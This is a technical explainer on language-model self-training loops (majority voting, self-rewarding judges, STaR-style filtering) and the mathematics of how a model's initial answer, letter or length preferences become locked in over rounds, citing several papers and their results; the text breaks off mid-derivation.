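# Self-training loops that reinforce a model's own selections: how a preference locks in and how to detect it

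## How a model comes to train on its own selections

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing from those probabilities. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers refine the model with examples of good answers or rewards for them, so a person or an automated system has to decide which answers are good. In a self-training loop, the model does much of this work itself. It produces answers, a selection step keeps some of them, often based on the model's own vote or judgment, and the model is then trained on the kept answers before the process repeats.

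A model that slightly favours one answer, style or option letter will produce more of it, may also select more of it, and then trains on the result. Over repeated rounds, this preference can lead to lock-in, where one answer or habit is so dominant that further rounds of the same loop do not reverse it. Whether this happens depends largely on how the loop selects outputs and trains on them.

### Why developers use such loops

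*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes the usual way to train reasoning models: sample several solutions to a problem, reward those whose final answer matches a reference answer, and make the rewarded solutions more probable. Every problem therefore needs a reference answer, and these are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the supervision bottleneck. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), adds that human feedback may carry too little information once a model matches its supervisors in some field.

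Training on filtered model output is already common. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps updated, describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. His best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its developers sampled answers from a late version of the model, filtered them, and trained on a set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. The companies that build the most complex models have not published full details, so it is hard to know how much they rely on the models' own judgments to select training data.

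### Generate, select, train, repeat

Each pass through the loop is called a round. The model generates several answers to each of many questions, and a selection signal determines which answers to keep. This signal may be a majority vote, the model's own judgement or an outside check. The model is then trained on the kept answers, called the kept set, which makes similar answers more probable. The next round samples from the updated model. An answer that is treated as correct only because the model selected it, and that nobody has checked, is usually called a pseudo-label.

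The model's probabilities influence this cycle before any selection happens, because they affect which answers are checked and how often. Even a perfect check can't select an answer that the model never samples. If the check is poor, an answer that the model samples often has many chances to pass.

Rounds vary in length. A step is one gradient update, a small adjustment of the model's parameters. A finetuning round may contain dozens or thousands of steps, while in some reinforcement-learning loops every round is one step.

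### Probabilities, logits and three ways to train

A logit is another way of writing a probability. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them probability p, the logit of that answer is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 1 means 73%, and a logit of 3 means 95%. The same increase in a logit changes the probability less when the probability is already near 0% or 100%. For example, adding 0.5 to the logit raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%.

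When a model chooses among four options, each option has a logit z, and its probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all four. Suppose the model has no idea which option is right, so the logits would all be equal, but a habit adds 0.5 to the logit of A. The model then chooses A about 35% of the time instead of 25%, a difference that is easy to miss in a handful of answers.

Supervised finetuning trains the model to imitate each kept answer. It raises the probability of every token in the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss excludes the question's tokens, as Lambert explains. Training does not use the discarded answers, but they tend to lose probability because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one.

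In a policy-gradient update, each sampled answer y gets a reward r(y), and its advantage A(y) is that reward minus the average reward for the question. The update moves the parameters along the average of A(y) × ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives the answer and ∇ log π(y) points in the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. Suppose 20 of 32 sampled answers get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.625, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of +0.375 and each unrewarded one −0.625. Training makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. If all 32 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

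Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It minimises −ln σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)), where Δ is the amount by which a response's log-probability has risen relative to a reference copy of the model, and σ is the function given above that turns a logit into a probability. Training widens the gap between Δ_chosen and Δ_rejected, and β sets how strongly it penalises movement away from the reference copy. The model can learn to favour any feature that regularly distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, such as length if the chosen ones happen to be longer.

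### What decides which answers survive

Majority vote is the simplest selection signal to automate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) took 16 maths problems at a time and had the model write 32 solutions to each. A program grouped the solutions by final answer, leaving out any without a readable one, and used the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. Solutions that matched it received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, and one policy-gradient update followed. Reinforcement learning of this kind typically samples 16 to 64 answers per question already, so the vote requires no extra computing.

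Majority voting depends on agreement among samples correlating with correctness. The correlation was strong enough to produce large early gains, but prolonged training on the larger problem sets ended in collapse. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. He et al. group it with rewards for confidence, such as the probability the model assigns to its own output, because in both cases the reward comes from the model alone.

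A model can also grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes several responses to a prompt, then scores each one under a second prompt that tells it to act as a judge. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a DPO pair. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that pairs with equal scores are discarded. The first paper reports that both the answers and the judging improved over the rounds, which it calls "a kind of virtuous circle", but says the gains would probably level off in realistic use.

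Later work varies the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) compares a reward for agreement among the model's samples with a baseline in which a frozen copy of the starting model judges each answer separately with a yes or no. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a model to grade responses against a list of criteria and uses the same model, refreshed after every update, to audit the grading, with no outside labels in the reward. The difference matters for lock-in because a refreshed judge's bias can grow along with the generator's, while a frozen judge's bias stays as it was at the start.

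A model's judgment of a response can be the same thing as its confidence in that response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a loop in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current model, so responses the model was more likely to write get higher rewards.

An outside check, rather than the model, can decide which outputs to train on. A historical example is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and questions with known answers but no worked reasoning. It prompted the model with a few worked examples to write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. It then kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, finetuned on it, and repeated the cycle until performance levelled off. The first round had 40 training steps, and each later round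 had 20% more than the one before.

Without a change, the loop stalls because questions the model gets wrong add no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer to those questions as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. The model reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, close to the 73.0% of a finetuned model thirty times as large. They also point out that keeping only correct samples approximates a policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

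Such a filter checks only the final answer. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to inspect the reasoning in kept examples and found flawed reasoning behind some correct answers. The share of such examples rose by 9% on average when the loop favoured harder questions.

A preference for an option letter can survive a filter that keeps only correct answers in the same way. For example, a model that is purely guessing on five-option questions might choose B 40% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. If the right answers are spread evenly across the five letters, the filter keeps one fifth of the guesses for each letter, so B still makes up 40% of the kept guesses, even though all of them are correct.

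Outside checks don't have to involve human labels. He and colleagues point to programs that run code against tests and software that verifies formal proofs, neither of which becomes less reliable as the model changes. Outside checks can also be combined with the model's own judgments. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models that reason about sound, gives equal weight to a reward for the correct final answer and the model's pairwise comparisons of its own reasoning.

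### Continuing from the last model or restarting from the original

A loop's designer also has to decide which model each round trains. Continuing means that the next round trains the model that the last round produced. Restarting means going back to the original model every time and training it on the newest kept set, so that the data are the only thing a round inherits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, write both versions out as algorithms. Let M₀ be the original model, M_j the model after round j, and D_j the data for round j, which come from the previous model in either case:

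- restarting: M_j = train(M₀, D_j)
- continuing: M_j = train(M_{j−1}, D_j)

When each round restarts from the original model, a habit persists only if the model learns it again from the kept data. When each round continues from the previous model, the parameter changes accumulate. Suppose one round's data can raise an answer's logit by at most 0.3. Ten continued rounds can then raise it by 3, taking a two-way choice from 50% to 95%, while ten restarted rounds can take it only to 57%. Real rounds are less regular, since data from a model with a stronger habit may also raise the logit by more, but Roe and colleagues did find more amplification when they continued than when they restarted.

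Published methods differ on whether to restart from the original model each round or continue from the latest one. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting. Koh and colleagues, who call the two options resetting and accumulating, compared them and found that continuing usually worked better. Average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 79.0% for one variant of the STaR loop and from 67.8% to 78.8% for another, with 16.4% and 37.9% less computing, respectively. On this evidence, a developer looking at accuracy and computing would choose to continue, which also gives a habit more room to build up. The majority-vote loop of Shafayat and colleagues always continues, because each step updates the model produced by the previous step.

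In their DPO loop, Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each round as the reference. The penalty for moving away from the reference therefore limits how far the model moves within one round, but does not directly limit how far it is from the original model after ten rounds.

### Letter, position and content habits

A single answer to a multiple-choice question gives little evidence of why the model chose it. For example, the question of how many moons Mars has can be shown with its four options in two orders, where both the labels and the numbers change position.

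| Place in the list | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. 7 | C. 2 |
| 2 | B. 2 | D. 7 |
| 3 | C. 1 | A. 4 |
| 4 | D. 4 | B. 1 |

Suppose the model picks "A. 7" in the first order. It may have a letter habit (choosing the label A whatever the option says), a position habit (choosing whatever comes first) or a content habit (here, preferring the number 7). In longer answers, a content habit can be a preference for length or a certain tone. In the second order, the letter habit leads to 4, the position habit to 2 and the content habit to 7. The position habit gives the correct answer here, so a correct answer does not rule out a habit. If the labels had stayed in the sequence A, B, C, D, the letter and position habits would have led to the same choice in each order.

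Such habits can affect how a model selects answers as well as how it writes them. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a language model to judge each pair of texts twice and reports position consistency of 79.5–83.3%. The project kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which the two passes agreed. Without this check, a loop that accepts the judge's first verdict will produce some DPO pairs that reflect where a response appeared in the prompt. A judge that sees one answer at a time can't favour the first in a list, but it can still favour long answers.

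A preference may be right (2 moons), wrong (7 moons) or irrelevant to the task (the letter A). When the selection signal comes from the model alone, the loop reinforces all three alike, because the signal is not checked against the truth. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to be confident on 25 maths problems, one problem at a time. On 22 of them, training strengthened the initial preference, correct or not; on the other three, the model's most probable answer changed between right and wrong. An outside check would stop most of the wrong preferences but do less against the irrelevant ones, as the guessing model above illustrates. Ding lists several irrelevant preferences that a language model might carry from question to question: a preferred format, a leaning towards short answers, a favourite number, a bias towards one answer token. On four-option questions with evenly spread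 answers, a preference for A is correct a quarter of the time, so examples of it will keep passing even a perfect answer key.

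## Theory of a single question: why one answer takes over, and which one

A loop can lock into one answer without selecting among its samples. Suppose a model gives answer A probability p and answer B probability 1 − p. Each round draws N answers, keeps all of them, and trains the model until its probability of A equals the share of A in the sample. That share is p on average, so the round favours neither answer. But the share in a finite sample rarely equals p. With p = 0.60 and N = 32, it has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the next round starts from the share this round produced.

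The quantity p(1 − p) measures how undecided the model is. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero once one answer has all the probability. Each round of sampling adds a variance of p(1 − p)/N to the share, which multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) by 1 − 1/N. With 32 samples per round, the expected value halves about every 22 rounds, and with 1,000 samples, about every 693. Eventually all the samples in a round give the same answer, and the model can't produce the other one again. Population geneticists use the same equations, the Wright–Fisher model, for a gene variant that spreads or dies out by chance.

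Because no round changes the expected share, the chance that A takes over equals its starting probability. A model that begins at 55% for A ends with A in 55% of runs and with B in the other 45%. Each run locks in, but the initial lean is not amplified on average, so a single run that settles on one answer is not enough to show that the selection step favoured that answer. Weaker training only slows lock-in. If each round moves the model a fraction f of the way to the sample share, the factor becomes 1 − f²/N.

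### What repeated learning does to a prior

Unlike the copying model above, which has no preferences, a real language model starts with many. Cognitive scientists study the effect of such preferences through iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from examples that the previous learner produced. Every learner starts with the same prior, a probability P₀(h) for each hypothesis h about how questions map to answers. After a learner sees data d, its posterior P(h | d) is proportional to P(d | h) × P₀(h).

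Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if each learner in a chain draws its hypothesis at random from the posterior, the chain eventually visits each hypothesis in proportion to its prior probability, whatever examples started it. Both steps of the chain, drawing data from a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis from the data, leave the joint distribution P₀(h) × P(d | h) unchanged. With a 60:40 prior over two hypotheses, the chain spends 60% of its generations on the first in the long run and keeps switching between them. It doesn't lock in because every learner starts from the original prior, much like a self-training loop that restarts from the original model each round.

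Learners that always adopt the most probable hypothesis can amplify the prior. Suppose the first hypothesis produces answer A 80% of the time, the second produces B 80% of the time, the prior is again 60:40, and each generation passes on two answers. The next learner adopts the first hypothesis after seeing two As and the second after seeing two Bs. One A and one B are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the learner then adopts the first, which has the higher prior. The probability of switching is therefore 0.2² = 4% from the first hypothesis and 1 − 0.8² = 36% from the second, and in the long run the chain spends 90% of its generations on the first. A prior of 51:49 would give the same result.

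*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models and adds a filter that removes unsuitable hypotheses. Under its theorem, after enough generations, learners that pick the most probable hypothesis put all their belief on one hypothesis, a local maximum of the prior among those that pass the filter. How closely a real chain approaches that limit depends on the amount of data. In the example above, the chain still leaves the favoured hypothesis in 4% of generations. If each generation passed on one answer instead of two, there would be no ties for the prior to break, and the chain would spend half its time on each hypothesis.

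Their first experiment used models that learned only from examples in the prompt, without parameter updates. The task involved objects that might switch on a light. A model read some examples, stated a rule that marked each object as on, off or undetermined, and wrote new examples for the next copy of itself. With five objects, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Over the generations, the model's probability concentrated on very few of them. This happened faster at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random.

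To plant a bias, Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and added a line to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. They tried six prompts with biases of different strengths. When the examples were weak evidence for the true rule, the probability of a rule with the screen off went to one under five of the six prompts. Strong evidence made the bias harder to amplify.

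They then tested filters, using eight starting examples that fitted both a rule with the screen off and a rival rule. With an older version of GPT-3.5 and no filter, the final rule explained 4.8 of the eight examples on average and had the screen off in 70% of runs. These figures were 7.0 and 40% when the model checked its own rule, and 7.7 and 80% when an outside program checked it. The outside check improved accuracy most but did not reduce the bias, because a biased rule could explain every example.

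The preference can also be one that nobody planted. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues had models extend a list of acronyms and counted how many were common English words. When the first 20 acronyms included 4 to 10 common words, unfiltered copying ended with 93–98% common words. With starting shares of 10–50%, a filter that passed only uncommon ones kept the share between 22% and 50%, limiting the preference without removing it.

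Only their last experiment changed the model's parameters. They trained Llama-2-7B with repeated rounds of DPO on its own responses, which a separate language model ranked for helpfulness. Responses grew much longer than those of the starting model or of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept the responses helpful, although a stronger instruction made them less helpful. This loop fits the theory loosely, since each round continued from the previous round's model and the judge was a separate model. It does show a habit of writing long responses growing under selection that was meant to reward helpfulness.

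### The majority-vote update

Majority voting adds a selection signal that depends on the answers themselves. He and colleagues analyse it by first asking what a round would do if training ran to completion. The model π maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model π_ref. The solution is

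π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 otherwise, every response that ends in that answer has its probability multiplied by e^(1/β) before the division by Z. If the majority answer starts the round with total probability p, it finishes with

p* = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing p* by 1 − p* cancels the denominator, so one fully optimised round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and raises its log-odds by 1/β. With β = 1, an answer with probability 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41. One round raises the log-odds to 1.41, which is a probability of 0.80, and the next two rounds raise the probability to 0.92 and then 0.97. The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

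The rise builds up from round to round because He and colleagues make the current model the reference in each new round. If the original model stayed the reference, the best policy for the same majority answer would be the same in every round, and the probability in the example would reach 0.80 and stay there.

In practice, a round usually makes one gradient update, which moves p only part of the way to p*. He and colleagues write this as p_new = p + f × (p* − p), with f between 0 and 1. With f = 0.1 and β = 1, the first update raises p from 0.60 to 0.62. Under their theorem, p converges to 1, and the remaining probability 1 − p is eventually multiplied by a roughly constant factor each round. When each round is fully optimised, that factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. The final model gives only the original majority answer, but its different ways of reaching that answer keep their original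 proportions.

The theorem assumes that each update makes real progress and that the majority answer never changes. The second assumption settles in advance which answer wins. He and colleagues justify it by arguing that, with enough samples, the most frequent answer is the most probable one by the law of large numbers, and training then makes it more probable. They checked the assumption on four maths problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started at 7–15% and reached 98.5–99.8% by step 50, and none changed. The paper also describes the check as covering 200 iterations.

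The assumption that the more probable answer wins every vote almost always holds with 1,024 samples, but loops of this kind usually take far fewer. For two answers at 60% and 40%, the chance that the less probable one wins a vote of 1,024 is below one in a billion. With 32 samples the chance is 13%, and with 8 it is 29%, counting half of the ties as wins. If training is complete in each round and β = 1, winning the first vote raises the less probable answer from 40% to about 64%, which makes it the favourite. Once later rounds are included, the answer that began at 40% takes over in about a quarter of runs with 8 samples and an eighth with 32. The sequence 0.60, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 therefore describes only runs in which the leader wins every vote.

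Smaller updates make a single vote less decisive, but they don't guarantee that the leading answer wins. In the confidence-reward runs described earlier, each on a single problem, the model's most probable answer switched between right and wrong on three of the 25 problems. The theorem explains why probability concentrates on one answer, but it doesn't predict which one when two answers start close together.

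### A short race between close answers

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of each outcome for questions with a fixed list of one-token answers, such as option letters. At each step, the model samples G answers, and the most frequent is identified, with ties broken at random. If that answer makes up a share f of the sample, a policy-gradient update raises its logit in proportion to f(1 − f) and lowers the logit of each other answer in proportion to f times that other answer's share.

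Suppose eight samples split five for A and three for B. The logit of A rises by 0.234 times the step size η, and the logit of B falls by the same amount. A five-to-three vote for B does the opposite, and a unanimous vote changes neither logit. When A and B are almost equally probable, the winner of each vote is close to a coin toss, so the gap between their logits wanders at random.

On average, though, the most probable answer gains on every rival, as long as each vote has at least three samples. With two samples, the answers either agree, which changes nothing, or tie, which makes the reward random. With three or more, a larger lead makes the answer more likely to win the vote, and each win widens the lead. While the lead is small, its average growth is proportional to its size, so a lead that arises by chance grows exponentially.

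This leads to what Hwang and colleagues call the lock-in law. If the leader's logit exceeds the runner-up's by ζ at the start, then for small steps

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > ζ / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable and σ is a constant calculated from the starting probabilities and the number of samples. The runner-up wins if the accumulated noise of the early votes exceeds the initial gap. Their simulations with eight answers and eight samples per vote show how narrow the contested range is. Two answers had about 20% each and six others had about 10% each, with η = 0.03.

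| Initial gap in logits | Leader and runner-up at the start | Runner-up wins, by the law | Runner-up wins, in 40,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 20.4% and 19.6% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.073 | 20.7% and 19.3% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 0.147 | 21.5% and 18.6% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

The six other answers together held 60% of the probability but won no runs. Copying without selection would have given them 60% of the wins. A majority vote therefore favors the leading answer as well as speeding up drift. Here, a lead of 1.4 percentage points over the nearest rival gave the leading answer an 84% chance of taking over.

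The step size η also changes the odds. Noise enters the law through √η, so smaller steps average over more votes before the outcome settles. In the table's second row, cutting η from 0.03 to 0.01 reduces the runner-up's chance from 16% to 4%. A smaller step size makes the initially favored answer more likely to win, but it does not prevent lock-in.

The outcome is usually settled long before it is visible in the probabilities. The random phase lasts for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while reaching 95% takes longer by a factor that grows with ln(1/η). In 90% of one set of 4,000 simulated runs, the lead changed for the last time well before the typical run locked in. If several answers start with almost equal probabilities, the winner is the one with the largest sum of starting logit and independent normal noise. Three answers that began at 25% each won 34%, 33% and 33% of simulated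 runs.

### How trailing answers shift the boundary

The law so far treats each answer's logit as a number that training can adjust independently. In a neural network, all the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers option C's logit may also lower option A's. Hwang and colleagues describe these side effects with a matrix called a kernel, K = JJᵀ, where J contains the gradient of each answer's logit with respect to the trained parameters. The entry for A and C shows how much a push on C's logit moves A's.

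Trailing answers rarely win a vote, so training pushes them down on average. If A is more strongly coupled to them than B is, A goes down with them and B gains, even when A and B win equally often. The boundary between starts that A usually wins and starts that B usually wins then no longer lies at a tie. The corrected law is

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > (ζ + S) / (σ√η)),

where S is the total shift from these side effects, discounted over the course of the race, and σ now includes the noise they add. A negative S helps the runner-up.

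They illustrate this with an invented kernel for three answers, of which the third starts at 20%. Answer 1 must lead answer 2 by 0.084 in logits, about 41.7% against 38.3%, to have an even chance of taking over. From an exact tie with η = 0.01, the formula gives answer 2 about a 96% chance. Smaller steps would make that outcome more certain, since they reduce the noise without changing the shift. A model's initial probabilities therefore don't fully predict which answer will take over, and the direction of the shift depends on the network.

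The corrected formula still assumes that the two leading answers stay ahead of the rest, but coupling can let another answer overtake them. In a constructed example with four answers at 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, pushing down the fourth answer raises the third, which then wins 90% of simulated runs. The kernel and the starting probabilities are enough to check the assumption before any training.

### Training runs on ten-option questions

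Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They used 500 questions per model for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The models answered with a letter, without written reasoning. Each question had at most 400 tokens, the ten letters together held at least 80% of the model's probability, and no letter started at 95% or more. For the smaller Qwen model, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 questions, so the early competition between these two letters could decide whether training taught the correct answer.

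Each run trained one question by majority vote and stopped when a letter reached 95%. Training adjusted LoRA parameters, small matrices added to a frozen model. The reference setting used eight samples per vote and a median η of 0.1. Other settings used 4, 16 or 32 samples, or raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of three. There were 4,765 such runs on the smaller Qwen model, 2,631 on Llama and 1,000 on the larger Qwen model. A further 4,500 runs on the smaller Qwen model changed the optimiser or the scaling of the reward.

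Before any training, they measured the kernel for each run and simulated the race 2,000 times with the kernel held at its starting value. This gave a probability for each outcome with no constants fitted to the results. They compared these probabilities with a logistic regression on the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy, fitted to the actual outcomes. The comparison covered only runs in which the simulation gave the leader a 1–99% chance of losing, so near-certain cases did not inflate the scores.

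They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The simulation beat the regression by 0.057 to 0.084 in settings it had not been developed on, including the second model family and the larger model. The formula with the shift did almost as well as the simulation, while the version that ignores side effects did badly:

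| Model and number of runs | Simulation | Formula with the shift | Formula without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2,256 runs | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 416 runs | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1,164 runs | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with changed optimiser or reward scaling, 1,674 runs | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.218 |

For Llama, the version that ignores the side effects predicted worse than a constant forecast of 50%. It fit the outcomes only with a step size 12 to 40 times the real one. It can never favour the runner-up, but the measured kernels often did.

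The table excludes races in which the advance check predicted that a third letter would catch up with the leaders. The check flagged 0.5–14% of the evaluated runs, depending on the group. Among flagged runs with three or more close letters, a third letter won 31–61% of the time, about as often as the simulation predicted.

The forecasts are better at ranking outcomes than at giving exact probabilities. They were somewhat overconfident for the small models and underconfident for the 7-billion-parameter model. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated. Letters also reached 95% sooner than predicted, because the kernel grew late in training. Free-form answers, long reasoning and larger models remain untested, as do training objectives with clipping or a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

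The single-question runs stopped at 95%, so they cannot show whether a decision lasts. In sets of questions that shared parameters and were trained for 300 steps, a letter reached 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other letter overtook it afterwards on any of them. If the questions were independent, zero reversals in 1,792 would put the reversal rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But questions in a set influence one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

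The arithmetic of the update makes this stability plausible. With two answers at 95% and 5%, eight samples per vote and η = 0.1, about two thirds of the votes are unanimous and change nothing. The trailing answer wins roughly one vote in 5,000, and each win reduces the logit gap by at most 0.05. The gap is about 2.9, so closing it would take about 59 such wins, with none for the leading answer. More steps of the same loop are therefore very unlikely to reverse the choice once the split reaches 95% to 5%.

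Hwang and colleagues do not say in the main text whether each question's options stayed in the same order throughout training. Their method is consistent with a fixed order, because it describes each question with one set of ten starting logits and one kernel, and reordering the options would create a new prompt with its own logits and kernel. If the order was fixed, a run that locks into B could reflect a preference for the letter, its position or the option's content. Hwang and colleagues can predict which letter wins, but their experiments do not identify why the model favoured it.

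### What the self-rewarding guarantees cover

The loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* also sharpens the model's preferences, though the paper seems to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with repeated rounds. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and the loop rewards each response with its own log-probability. If training reaches the exact minimum of the paper's loss, each round multiplies the log-odds between two responses by 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, a 60:40 split becomes 69:31, then 84:16 and 96:4. The majority vote adds a fixed amount to the leader's log-odds, while this reward multiplies them, so a larger lead grows by more.

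The theorem concerns learning this update from n training examples per round. It assumes that the model class contains the best solution to the round's objective and that β is at most on the order of 1/√n. It also assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the model's most probable response has probability at least c, and its log-probability exceeds that of the next most probable response by at least γ.

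The initial model enters through κ₀, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most likely response. A confident model has a κ₀ near 1, and a model that spreads its probability over a thousand responses has one near 1,000. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

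A poor start affects the guarantee however many rounds follow, because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including round 0, before training. κ₀ is therefore at most 1/c, so the second term in the brackets never exceeds the first. The claim that a poor start stops mattering is based on the second term, which shrinks exponentially with T, but the first term does not shrink, so further rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

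This restriction is serious for long responses. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its total probability is about 0.00003. With n = 10,000, the first term alone puts the bound above 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Since the bound is on a share of prompts, a value above 1 guarantees nothing. The result is more informative for short answers that the model already clearly favours.

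Even where the bound is tight, it measures only how concentrated the model's probability is on one response. The "optimal" response in the theorem is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that goes from 60% to 99% on a wrong answer satisfies the guarantee as well as one that does the same on a right answer. The theorem never compares responses with the truth, so it does not support the paper's description of the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

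The results of He and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues are therefore compatible with it. In all three analyses, rewarding a model's own preferences concentrates its probability, but the analyses start from different assumptions about the model's initial state. The self-rewarding bound grows as 1/γ, so it becomes useless when two responses are nearly tied, which is the case the lock-in law describes. Two models that begin with opposite preferences can both meet the self-rewarding guarantee and lock into opposite answers.

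## Theory of many questions: how a shared habit spreads

In the single-question theory, a model settles on an answer to each question separately. If it leans towards A on half the questions and towards B on the other half, each preference strengthens and the split stays roughly even. But majority-vote loops can end with the model giving the same answer to every question, mostly when the training set is large. Ding attributes this outcome to the model using the same parameters for every question.

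Ding's model has N questions with two possible answers, + and −. On question i, the logit of + is

z_i = u_i + λv.

The number u_i affects only question i, while raising v by 1 raises every question's logit by λ. This makes v the simplest kind of shared direction, a change in a model's parameters that moves its answers to many questions the same way. If + stands for option A and − for option B, a positive v is a habit of choosing A.

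### The average effect of one vote

Ding's loop takes a majority vote over three answers to each question. Each answer is either + or −, and p is the probability of +. Rewarding a + answer raises the logit of + in proportion to 1 − p, and rewarding a − answer lowers it in proportion to p.

Take any one of the three answers. With probability p it is +, and then it is in the majority unless the other two are both −, which has probability (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it is −, and then it is in the majority unless the other two are both +, which has probability p². The average change in the logit, or drift, is therefore

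F(z) = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p)[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The drift is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, so when a question is trained alone, the model moves towards the answer it currently favours. The drift peaks at 0.096 when p ≈ 0.79 and shrinks as the model approaches certainty. Subtracting the average reward, as the policy-gradient update described earlier does, reduces the drift to two thirds of its size but doesn't change its shape.

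### Why a common push grows only while questions are undecided

Suppose the model starts with a logit of +a on half of the questions and −a on the other half. The drifts of the two halves cancel, so v does not change on average. If we then add a small shift w to every logit, the model's existing confidence determines whether training enlarges or reverses the shift.

With a = 0.5, the model gives the more likely answer to each question a probability of 62%. Raising v by 0.1 moves the logits to 0.6 and −0.4, where the drifts are +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is about +0.01, so training increases v further. With a = 2, the more likely answer has a probability of 88%. The same shift moves the logits to 2.1 and −1.9, where the drifts are +0.076 and −0.084. Their average is −0.004, so training pushes v back.

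For small shifts, the average drift is F′(a) × w, where F′ is the slope of the drift:

F′(z) = p(1 − p)[½ − 6(p − ½)²].

The slope is positive when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 (a logit between −1.32 and 1.32). In this range, a shift strengthens the pull of questions that already lean in its direction and weakens the pull of the others. Outside the range, greater confidence weakens the pull, so the shift shrinks. The range is narrower for votes with more samples, running from about 0.29 to 0.71 with 16 samples per question.

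### The race that sets a critical number of questions

Each training step uses a batch of questions drawn from the N available. The parameter u_i changes only when question i is in the batch, so it receives 1/N of the training signal on average. Every question in every batch contributes to v. If η is the step size, t counts steps and ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all questions, then

du_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) and dv/dt = ηλ⟨F⟩,

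which together give

dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩.

The second term contains λ twice because λ scales both the signal that reaches v and the effect of v on each logit.

Two processes now compete. The model's confidence a on each question grows at the rate (η/N)F(a), which moves the questions out of the undecided range. The common shift w grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w. Doubling the number of questions N halves the first rate and leaves the second unchanged, so the shift has twice as long to grow.

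Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the problem and gives d ln w / da = λ²N × F′(a)/F(a). By the time the questions leave the undecided range, where the drift has its maximum F* = 0.096, the shift has grown by a factor of

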